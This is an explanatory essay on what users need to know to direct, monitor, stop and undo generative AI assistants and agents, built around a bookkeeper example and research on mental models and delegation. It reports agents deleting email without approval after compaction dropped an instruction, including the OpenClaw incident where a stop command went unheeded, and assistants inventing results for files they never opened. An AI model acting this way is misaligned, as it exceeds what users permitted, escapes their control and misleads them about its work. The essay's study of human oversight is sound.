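# What Users Must Understand About Generative AI Systems in Order to Control Them

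## What control means here, and what there is to understand

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, code and other material from instructions in ordinary language. The most familiar are chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model fitted to an enormous body of text. Many of these assistants now also work as agents, which take a goal from a user and run commands, edit files or send email to reach it.

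Companies and regulators expect the people who use generative AI systems to supervise them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, emphasises effective human oversight. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when an output may be inappropriate or harmful. Most users have no training in the technology, and researchers disagree about how much users would need to know about it.

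### The four parts of control

Control here means a user's ability to direct a system, notice when it goes wrong, stop it, and undo what it did. Specialists in system safety, which studies accidents in aircraft, medical devices and the like, use the term somewhat more narrowly. Drawing on that field, Rismani and colleagues define user control as the ability to influence, override or intervene on a system's behaviour intentionally. The definition used here includes noticing because an override is useless to somebody who sees no reason to use it, and undoing because an agent's effects on ledgers, inboxes and bank accounts remain after it stops.

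In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a twelve-person firm connects an assistant to the accounting software, the bank feed and the office email account. She asks it to reconcile the quarter's invoices, which means matching each invoice to a payment and listing any left unmatched. Any one of the four parts can fail here even if the other three don't.

Suppose she writes "clear the old unmatched items", meaning that the assistant should look into them, and it writes them off as bad debts. Only her direction of the assistant has failed, because she sees the write-offs in the activity log within a minute, halts the run and reverses the entries. On another day her instruction is clear, but two suppliers have each billed £480 and the assistant pairs each invoice with the other supplier's payment. She could halt the run and reverse the entries in two clicks, but she doesn't, because the totals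 balance and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

A user may be able to undo an AI assistant's actions even when she can't stop them. Suppose she sees the assistant filing receipts under the wrong headings and types "stop", but her message sits in a queue until the batch has finished. She restores the morning's backup and loses an hour. In other cases, she can stop the assistant but can't undo what it has done. If it emails an overdue notice to a customer who paid last week, she can halt the run before a second notice goes out, but she can't recall the first.

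The separation matters because knowledge may help with one part of control and not another. If the bookkeeper had known that the assistant sometimes mixes up payments of equal amounts, she might have caught the swapped payments. But knowing about language models would not have helped her recall an email after it was sent.

### From training to action

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large collection of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, the model can assign probabilities to what might come next, given the text so far. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, contrasts these probabilities with a table of canned answers, which the model does not contain. To write a reply,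 the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

In post-training, developers adjust the same weights again, using sample instructions paired with good responses, and human judgements of which outputs are better. Much of an assistant's obliging manner comes from this stage, and some comes from standing instructions that the product supplies. Because post-training changes the weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, Lin rejects the common view of it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

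The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. If the bookkeeper corrects a mistake, her correction doesn't change the model. It remains only as text, either in the conversation or in a separate store, such as a user profile. The product can add the stored text to a conversation later.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. The product combines the prompt with the product's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the contents of any documents the assistant has opened. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

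An agent runs the model in a loop. The surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, such as a request to open invoice 1041. It carries them out with a tool and adds the results to the context, and the model then produces its next output. Permissions determine which tools and files the agent can reach. Some products also show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. The bookkeeper therefore has two ways to forbid payments. She can write "never pay anything without asking me", which adds an instruction to the context that the model usually, but not always, follows. Or she can withhold access to the bank's payment function, so that no model output can move money.

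Long tasks overflow the context window. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular agents handle this by compaction, in which a language model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives a second reason for compaction, that response quality declines as a conversation grows. In OpenClaw, an agent people can run on their own computers, the full history stays on disk and only the text the model receives changes. A user may therefore scroll up, read her own instruction and reasonably believe that it still applies, even if the summary left it out.

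An instruction may be lost when a conversation is compacted into a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". They compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletions. Before compaction, the agent deleted mail without approval in none of 100 sessions; afterwards, it did so in 30 of 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the figure to 13, so the lost text explains much of the misbehaviour but not all of it.

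Summaries lose some kinds of instruction far more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) traced 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions through the next compaction. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can recover the goal from its own half-finished files, while a prohibition exists only in the conversation.

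The overall rate of loss is much less certain. In Wang and colleagues' controlled tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such restrictions, compared with nearly two thirds in the coding sessions. The coding sessions are probably the better guide to everyday use, because Wang's team mostly tested smaller models and placed the restrictions in long filler text, often assembled from unrelated conversations. Even at the coding sessions' rate, an instruction like "don't touch last year's accounts" has about a one in three chance of being lost in a single compaction. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a notice that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate, but the notice does not identify which of the bookkeeper's instructions was lost.

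In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent started deleting email from an inbox after Summer Yue had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* identifies Yue as Meta's director of AI alignment. According to the account reproduced in Willison (2026), the size of the inbox triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Yue noticed the deletions at once and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but this had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt the agent.

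### Five things a user might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean at least five different things, and arguments about whether users need it often depend on which one the speaker means.

| What a user might understand | In the invoice case | How a user comes to know it |
|---|---|---|
| How to operate the system | Where the pause button is, how to attach a bank statement | Mostly from use |
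| How it behaves | It sometimes confuses invoices for equal amounts | From use, where errors come to light |
| What character it presents | It comes across as a careful, obliging junior clerk | From use, within minutes |
| How developers trained it and how it generates text | It can produce a plausible invoice number that matches no invoice | From teaching |
| What its internals are doing | The numerical activity inside the model while it pairs an invoice with a payment | From specialists' instruments, and only in part |

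The table's second row, behavioural knowledge, is the hardest to classify. People quickly learn a system's visible failures, but the bookkeeper would not learn of the swapped £480 payments until a supplier complained. Practice also teaches people only how a system behaves under the conditions in which they practised. Yue's instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, and the trouble began when she used the same instruction on an inbox big enough to need compaction.

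Users also cannot count on the assistant to correct a false assumption. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that could not browse the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. In 450 conversations, about 4%, a user's request presupposed an ability that the assistant lacked, although some of those users may just have been testing it. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases. In the others, it qualified its reply or made up the result. Many current assistants do have these abilities, so these particular mistakes are out of date. But a user who receives a plausible summary of a web page still has no reason to suspect that the assistant never opened it.

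Ordinary use reveals so little about training and text generation that users have to be taught how they work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, a sample that *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes as weighted to be nationally representative. Of these adults, 45% thought that ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. The sample will have included people who never use such tools, but ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. Someone who pictures a database expects an answer to be either there or missing, and will not think to check whether the system made up an invoice number.

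### Mental models and Norman's two gulfs

A user's mental model of a system is whatever they know or assume about it, which they use to predict what the system will do and to choose what to do next. *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, describes people who pressed the clear key on their pocket calculators several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. The habit took almost no effort and worked on every calculator. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, unstable and usually technically inaccurate, and that they need only be good enough to get a workable result.

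People also base their mental model of a new thing on whatever it resembles. Google PAIR, which publishes guidance for designers, gives the example of users who assume that photo-tagging software tags photos as a person would, and then find that it misses a friend who has her back to the camera. A bookkeeper who thinks of her AI assistant as a junior clerk will expect a rule from January to still apply in March. Popowski et al. (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that such informal theories can still have predictive value. Thinking of the assistant as a clerk will serve the bookkeeper well on most days.

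Researchers distinguish functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, from structural ones, which also cover how it works. Rismani and colleagues took this distinction from earlier research on recommendation software and compared the two kinds of model in an experiment with 48 people writing cover letters. Behavioural knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the bookkeeper can know that her assistant confuses equal amounts without knowing why.

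Norman's later chapter, *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), shows more clearly why a model matters for control. People have goals, while machines have physical controls and states, and this mismatch creates two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a user wants and what she can tell the system. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system did and what she can understand of it. Old bath taps show both. A bather cares about temperature and total flow, but the taps set the hot and cold water separately, so she has to turn both at once to warm the bath at a constant flow, and with two spouts it is hard to judge the mixture. Norman's own refrigerator was worse, because it had one dial for the freezer and one for fresh food, yet each dial affected both compartments and any change took 24 hours to settle. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one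 cooling unit.

Manufacturers fixed the tap with a single lever that controls flow when moved in one direction and temperature when moved in the other, so bathers didn't need to learn plumbing. For the refrigerator, Norman thought a good description of the mechanism would probably have been enough. A gulf can be bridged either by designers changing the machine or by users learning how it works, and much of the present disagreement about generative AI is over which of them should do so.

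Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can type a request in plain language instead of hunting through menus, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the output is probabilistic. They add a gulf of envisioning, between having a goal and writing a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. The bookkeeper may not know whether the assistant can read scanned receipts, how many of the firm's habits she has to spell out, or what a good reconciliation from it would look like. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues compare someone in her position to a manager delegating to a team, who has to set goals, break them into tasks and judge other people's work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large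 Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge for designers.

Users must cross the gulfs of envisioning and execution to direct a system, and the gulf of evaluation to notice its errors. The gulfs describe stopping and undoing less well, because Norman's examples are taps and dials, which stay where the user leaves them, whereas an agent keeps acting.

### Four positions

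There are four views on how much of this a user needs to understand. The first is that users must know how the system works, because they cannot foresee new failures without understanding the causes. The second is that users need to know only how it behaves and can leave the reasons to engineers. The third is that users should reason about the assistant as a character, because post-training gives it fairly stable dispositions, so people can predict it much as they predict one another. The fourth is that control should not depend on users' understanding at all, and that designers should build permissions, limits and ways to reverse actions, all of which should work whatever the user believes.

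## The case that users must know how the system works

People who hold the first position think users of generative AI need to know how the system works as well as how to operate it, as pilots usually must to fly an aircraft safely. They reason that serious trouble tends to start in situations nobody has practised, where the procedures give no guidance and users have to understand the mechanism to work out what the system is probably doing and what would stop it.

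Much of the support for this view comes from safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues cite research on aviation, medical devices and vehicles in which operators with fuller and more accurate mental models of a system monitored it better, anticipated failures and intervened when an accident was close. Safety engineers also count poor mental models among the main obstacles to effective control.

### Drivers and cruise control

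Rismani and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) describes a simulator experiment with 78 experienced drivers. All of them learned to switch the system on and adjust it, and half also received detailed information about its function and limitations. In a test before the simulated drive, the better-informed half answered 93% of questions correctly and the others 66%.

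The researchers then staged three events to which the cruise control did not respond: a work zone, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle ahead that was offset from the driver's car. Among drivers who switched the system off, those with weaker mental models did so later in all three events and came much closer to the obstacle. There were few collisions, but the weaker group had more of them. Understanding made less difference to whether drivers switched the system off at all; the groups differed only in the motorcycle event. When the cruise control did start to slow for a vehicle ahead, both groups took over equally quickly.

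So the extra knowledge saved time mainly when the machine gave no sign that it was failing. The bookkeeper's assistant likewise gave no sign when it swapped the two £480 payments. The knowledge may help even before anything goes wrong. *Advanced vehicle technology* also put 78 drivers in a simulator, and those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often during early stretches of normal driving.

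This is good evidence that understanding helps, but it doesn't show that users need to know how a system works. The researchers sorted the drivers using a screening questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed in experience before the lesson began. The lesson also covered the system's limitations. Knowing these is behavioural knowledge, since a driver can learn that cruise control may miss a motorcycle without learning anything about its sensors. A cleaner test would teach every driver the same procedures and explain the mechanism to only half of them.

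### The phaser panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983) ran such a test in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. Their device was a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two buttons and four lights, and the goal was to make the last light flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal running and eight for faults. Half learned by rote. The other half first read that the panel fired the phasers of the starship Enterprise. In this account, power flowed from the ship to a booster and then into two accumulators, and the knob selected which accumulator fed the phasers. They studied a diagram of this system and had to pass a quiz on it. The starship was fictional, but the diagram correctly showed how the controls and lights depended on one another.

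The group that knew the mechanism learned a procedure in an average of 194 seconds, against 270 for the rote group, and got 80% of the later test trials right, against 67%. The experimenters had deliberately made some procedures inefficient. A week later, the group that knew the mechanism took a shortcut on 48% of the occasions when one existed, against 16% for the rote group.

Learning the mechanism took about 19 minutes, more than the roughly 13 minutes of training it saved. People also didn't always use what they knew. In one fault, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers would not fire, which meant that the phasers themselves had failed and trying the other accumulator would not help. About 80% of the group with the diagram tried it anyway, nearly as many as the 90% of rote learners who did.

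In a second experiment, ten people had to find the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the mechanism needed an average of 7.4 actions to fire the phasers for the first time, using a route that takes at least seven. Four of the other five averaged 26 actions, using a route that takes five. All five people who did not know the mechanism said that the device seemed unreliable or random, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But by its third run through the faults, this group needed no more actions than the other group had needed on its second.

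Trial and error therefore worked, and mistakes did no harm because the panel's phasers were imaginary. The bookkeeper can't try 26 wrong actions on the firm's bank account to learn what each one does. Knowing the mechanism would be valuable to her if it helped her handle an unfamiliar situation correctly the first time.

Kieras and Bovair claimed that knowing how a device works helps users only if it lets them infer what to do. They did not conclude that people should know how their devices work in general. Shallow, incomplete knowledge can be enough to infer what to do, and deep knowledge doesn't always help with this.

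*The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions* (Kieras, 1985) summarised a third experiment, which showed which part of the lesson had helped. Some people learned how the controls connected to the components. Others learned the Star Trek story and the general principles of how phaser systems operate, without the connections. Only learning the connections helped. Almost all earlier attempts to improve people's use of text editors by explaining how the editors work had failed, and Kieras thought this was probably because the explanations were not specific enough. He also cited a report that standard courses in electronics theory were of little or no use to people repairing complex equipment.

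By this standard, much of what a person might learn about language models is useless for control. The general principle "It predicts the next token" doesn't, on its own, help the bookkeeper decide what to do. "Your instructions are text in the context window, and a summary may replace them" is closer to the phaser diagram. She can infer from it that she should repeat "never pay anything without asking me" after a compaction or, better, withhold permission to make payments, a restriction that no summary can remove.

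In *Generative AI Literacy*, Zhang and Magerko (2025) draw 12 guidelines for schools and employers from 100 publications. They believe that people who lack a robust understanding of generative AI cannot use it effectively or responsibly. One of their guidelines also links a mechanism to an action, explaining that users need to repeat or reframe what they have told a model because its context window is limited. This advice is sound but limited, since repeating the lost instruction did not stop every unapproved deletion in Wang and colleagues' inbox test.

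### A radio station that adapts

The phaser panel followed fixed rules. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested a system closer to present-day AI, an internet radio service that adjusted its song choices to each listener's feedback. They randomly assigned 62 people, only one of whom had any background in computer science, to two groups. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and one group had another 15 minutes on how the service chose songs, including how it judged artists' similarity by the words people use to describe them. This was the kind of knowledge Kieras and Bovair had in mind. A listener who understood it could infer that a rare, specific word such as "Merseybeat" would steer a station better than a broad one such as "oldies".

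The participants then used the service at home for five days. The group that had learned the mechanism scored higher on a test of understanding at both the start and the end. Neither group's score changed significantly, so people learned little about how the service worked from using it. But the untaught group's average confidence that they understood the service rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, matching the taught group's by the end.

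That is the study's most useful finding for the first position, because it is evidence against the suggestion that people will learn what they need by using the system. It may not hold for every system. Kulesza and colleagues mention research in which people did learn what mattered through repeated use of gesture-recognition software.

The evidence that understanding gave listeners more control is much weaker. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and how well people understood the service at the end did not predict their satisfaction either. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting their stations had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in those answers. The paper's abstract also reports a significant link between improvement and satisfaction, but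 the test for satisfaction with the playlists gave a p-value of .053, just outside the usual cut-off of .05. Satisfaction is also a rough measure of control, since some listeners were unhappy because the library lacked the music they wanted.

### False beliefs about language models

Most users of a chat assistant start with some idea of how it works, and a wrong idea may be worse than none. Many Americans, for example, imagine that there is a database behind ChatGPT. If false beliefs lead to predictable mistakes, correcting the beliefs should prevent the mistakes.

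Lin sets out six misconceptions. Each takes something true about language models and stretches it into an account of the whole system.

| Belief | What is true in it | The error it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token | Dismissing what the model can do once it has tools |
| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns probabilities from a huge body of text | Treating bland output as inevitable, when prompts and settings can change it |
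| It copies its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Treating everything as copied, and so missing the cases where copying is a real risk |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store information separately | Trusting it to have learned from a chat, or designing a system as if nothing carries over |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Assuming that developers can undo post-training without cost |
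| It thinks as people do, or understands nothing | Models perform many tasks well without a human-like mind | Crediting the model with beliefs and desires, or dismissing its real abilities |

The beliefs about memory matter most to someone in the bookkeeper's position. If she thinks the assistant learns from her corrections, she won't repeat them. If she thinks it keeps nothing, she may paste in a customer's bank details without asking where they will end up. Lin suggests replacing "does the model remember me?" with questions whose answers a user can act on: where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it.

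A user who believes that a generative AI system is just autocomplete, and so "only writes text", may be careless about what she connects an agent to. This danger is easy to miss because the belief sounds like healthy scepticism and may do little harm in a chat window.

The beliefs about averages and removable filters matter less for everyday control. They are more likely to mislead people who test models or write rules for them, and Lin's worked examples are publishers' AI policies. The paper is also a conceptual argument. Lin explains why each belief would lead to a particular error, but doesn't measure how often users who hold the belief make that error.

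Records of real conversations come closer to that. O'Brien and colleagues checked 754 conversations that language models had flagged as suspicious and found a possible misconception in 450. That proportion, about 60%, reflects how well the models chose the conversations and doesn't measure how common misconceptions are among users.

In 221 of the 450 conversations, the user seemed to expect the assistant to read a web page or other online resource. One user told it to read documentation links "carefully and learn from them". Users treated it as a calculator in 85 conversations, asked it to run code in 84, and wanted a picture, a plot or other non-text output in 62. The assistant explicitly denied having an ability in only about a quarter of the conversations about online resources.

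O'Brien and colleagues inferred all of these beliefs from prompts, so they could not tell a mistaken user from a curious one. They also set aside misconceptions that left no clear trace in the logs, such as not realising that the same prompt can produce different answers. The remaining misconceptions were mostly about features. A short list of what the assistant could and couldn't do would have corrected most of them, without any explanation of how language models work. This weakens the study as support for the first position.

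But a user couldn't learn from a list of features what happens when a feature is missing. Most software gives an error message, but a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the information. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address that the assistant couldn't open. The assistant wrote code for columns named Month, Day and Hour, although the file recorded the time in a single column. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly. A user who knew how these models generate text might have suspected that the column names were guesses, instead of spending the afternoon checking a file that had nothing wrong with it.

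### Predicting failures from training

In another of the conversations, the assistant wrote code for the Titanic passenger list, a dataset many beginners practise on, and got the column names right, again without opening the file. This is probably because the Titanic column names appear often in its training data and the weather file's do not. If so, a user who knew how the model was trained could have predicted which program was more likely to fail.

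McCoy and colleagues turned this idea into a general argument in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They proposed understanding a language model by asking what problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting text, mostly from the internet. They predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common in that text, and better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words. More surprisingly, they predicted that this would hold even where likelihood has no bearing on the right answer.

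Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the same rule works for any message. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A user who had tested only ordinary sentences would have had no reason to expect the drop. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper would first check oddly spelt supplier names and invoice numbers that break the usual pattern.

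Those scores are now out of date. In 2024 the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, although it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text. Tools have made a bigger difference, because an agent that can write and run a short program can decode the cipher exactly, however unlikely the message.

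Lin gives a similar case from genetics. GeneGPT, a language model connected to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Anyone reasoning only from next-token prediction would have badly underestimated GeneGPT.

Training therefore suggests where an unaided model is likely to be weak, but whether a particular product will fail also depends on the tools it has, what is in its context and whether it used the right tool this time. The first position is more demanding than it looks, because users would have to know how the whole product works, and two products built on the same model may work quite differently.

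### Cars and telephones

Most people drive without understanding engines and make calls without understanding telephone networks, so they may not need to understand AI to use it either. Kieras and Bovair raised this objection themselves. They wrote that hardly anybody knew how the telephone system worked, yet almost everybody could operate it and, with a little instruction, even dial overseas. Kieras thought much the same was true of cars.

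Kieras and Bovair's explanation was that the steps for using a telephone are few and obvious, so the user has nothing to infer. They expected knowledge of the mechanism to help when a person has a new goal, has to work around a fault, or wants a more efficient method. Users of an AI assistant constantly have new goals, since almost any request can be a new task. By Kieras and Bovair's own account, then, the telephone is a poor comparison for an AI assistant.

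Defenders of the first position add that cars and telephones fail in more regular ways than AI systems do. A phone with a dead battery can't make any calls until someone charges it, and its owner will almost certainly notice. An AI assistant may match forty invoices correctly and get the forty-first wrong, in the same neat layout and confident tone. When its output is bad, the fault may lie in the prompt, the training data or the system's randomness, and O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that users have no obvious way to tell which. The cruise-control experiment also weakens the example of cars, because some cars now contain systems that fail silently in particular conditions, and drivers who understood one of these systems did better.

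I'd expect irregular failures to make understanding more valuable, but they also make it harder to get.

The phaser diagram was useful because a few lines on a page were enough to predict what the panel would do. Rismani and colleagues point out that AI writing assistants vary from one run to the next and change with every update, so it is hard to say what a correct mental model of one would be, and a user's model may soon be out of date. Kieras and Bovair warned that some mechanisms are too complex to be worth learning, and that a half-learned one can make performance worse. Recent experiments with language models raise the same concern. Even a bookkeeper who has learned the mechanism well will know only which invoices to check, and will still have to check them to find out which are wrong.

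## The case that users need only know how the system behaves

If learning how the assistant works only tells the bookkeeper which invoices to check, she might find that out more easily by seeing which ones it gets wrong. After a few months she might know that it handles ordinary invoices well, mixes up invoices for equal amounts and often gets credit notes wrong. She can decide what to check without knowing why these errors happen, just as a cook can allow for an oven that runs hot on one side without knowing the cause.

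Supporters of this position point out that the bookkeeper can do each piece of work herself, have the system do it and check the result, or use the result unchecked. To choose well, she needs an accurate sense of where the system fails, which the EU's AI Act will also expect of people who oversee high-risk systems. Supporters think this sense comes from use and feedback, so someone who doesn't know what a token is should be able to develop it.

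### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, defined this kind of knowledge formally. They studied when a system errs and set aside how it works. They define a system's error boundary as a function that assigns true or false to each input, according to whether the system's output is correct. The user's mental model is a similar function that marks the inputs on which she trusts the system. Where the two functions disagree, she either accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one.

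To see whether people can learn an error boundary, the researchers built a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line as defective or not. A player could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. What counted as defective was random, so players could not learn to label the objects themselves. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, and they got feedback after every object.

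Players learned when the errors followed a simple rule. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to reject small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones, and realised only after several more mistakes that colour didn't matter. Scores were higher when one description covered all the errors (red squares, say) than when it took two (red squares and small circles), and they generally fell as the objects gained more visible features.

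Irregular errors were harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but none of the others, players still improved with practice, although in the 70% version many distrusted Marvin even when it was right. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, players hardly improved, and only about half of them chose correctly.

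Each version had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well the average person learns. An assistant that matches forty invoices correctly and gets the forty-first wrong for no visible reason is more like the irregular Marvin than the one that failed on small circles. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer systems whose errors people can learn, even if those systems are sometimes slightly less accurate.

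### When to hand over a task

Knowing how often a system fails at a task doesn't settle whether to hand the task over. That also depends on what success saves and what failure costs. Let p be the chance that the assistant succeeds, g the user's gain when it does, and l her loss when it fails, both compared with doing the job herself. If she hands the task over and doesn't check the result, her average gain is

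p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l), the threshold above which handing over is worthwhile.

Suppose the assistant saves the bookkeeper 10 minutes when it reconciles a supplier's account correctly, and a mistake takes her 90 minutes to fix. The threshold success rate is 90/(10 + 90), or 90%. She believes the assistant succeeds 95% of the time, so she gives it the job and expects to save 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 minutes on average. If it really succeeds 80% of the time, she loses 18 − 8 = 10 minutes per task on average.

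The same false belief can be harmless when the stakes are lower. In each row below, the assistant succeeds 80% of the time and saves 10 minutes when it does.

| Minutes lost when it fails | Success rate needed | Average result per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Saves 6 minutes |
| 40 | 0.8 | Breaks even |
| 90 | 0.9 | Loses 10 minutes |
| 990 | 0.99 | Loses 190 minutes |

In the first row, a user who believes the success rate is 0.95 hands the task over, which would be the right choice even if she knew the true rate. A backup that cut the bookkeeper's repair time from 90 minutes to 10 would put her in that row. The second position is therefore most convincing where mistakes are quick to reverse. In the last row, the user would have to distinguish a 98% success rate from a 99.5% one, which few people could do from memory.

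Marvin's payoffs match the second row, since a wrong label cost four times what a right one earned. In the most irregular version, Marvin correctly labeled 85% of the objects outside the rule, just above the 80% threshold, so even a player who knew the rule perfectly would have earned only about a cent for each of these objects she accepted.

People may also misjudge the gain. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that they overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. If the assistant saves the bookkeeper 2 minutes instead of 10, her threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.98.

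Checking the assistant's work can make it worth using. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of the assistant's errors, and the bookkeeper redoes by hand any job that fails it. At a true success rate of 0.8, she saves 8 minutes on average, spends 4 on the check and loses 3.6 to errors she misses, which leaves her 0.4 minutes ahead. If she caught only 70% of the errors, she would lose 1.4 minutes and should do the job herself. But if she wrongly believes that the success rate is 0.95, she will skip the check she needs, because she expects to save 5 minutes without it and only 4.6 with it.

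Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that such switches occur generally when people delegate work that takes effort to check. In their model, an arbitrarily small difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the AI's output and the other to accept it unchecked or do the job by hand, even when both know exactly how reliable the AI is. A user's skill at spotting errors can therefore matter as much as her knowledge of how often they occur.

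Huang and colleagues also show that well-informed workers can make their employer worse off, because the two lose different amounts when the system fails. If a colleague does 60 of the 90 minutes of repair work, the bookkeeper's own threshold falls to 0.75. Handing over a job that the assistant gets right 80% of the time then saves her 2 minutes on average, though she and her colleague together lose 10, and knowing the error boundary better wouldn't change her decision.

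### From one answer to the next

Nobody can test an assistant on every question, so people see some of its answers and guess how well it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these guesses the human generalisation function. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

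To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to produce a change. A small language model fitted to the survey predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

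People often generalise about a language model as they would about another person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged what a language model would find difficult by what humans find difficult. This can make a better model more troublesome than a worse one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics, while trusting the first model only with arithmetic, so the better model makes more mistakes on the work she gives it.

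Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They used the fitted model to estimate what people would believe about each one, then scored how well those beliefs matched its right and wrong answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored best (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored worst (0.379) when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, although the best score at that ratio was only 0.392. At nine to one, the bookkeeper's ratio, GPT-4 still scored best. The reversal therefore appeared only when wrong answers were weighted very heavily, and nobody in the study handed a task to a model.

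All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. A recent experiment suggests that people still generalise too freely. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three unrelated tasks. The researchers scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and after each round people saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's accuracy.

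People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next, unrelated task with one about 3 points higher. Within a task, they moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. These estimates strongly predicted whether they let the assistant answer for them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that general-purpose systems can give the illusion of being competent at everything. If the assistant writes excellent letters to suppliers, the bookkeeper is likely to trust its reconciliations more than she should.

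Biswas and colleagues' results don't favour the first position either. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began with more optimistic estimates, and they didn't differ reliably from lower scorers in how often they handed over the decision.

### How accurate people think the answers are

The delegation rule is only as good as the user's estimate of p. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested such estimates by showing people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

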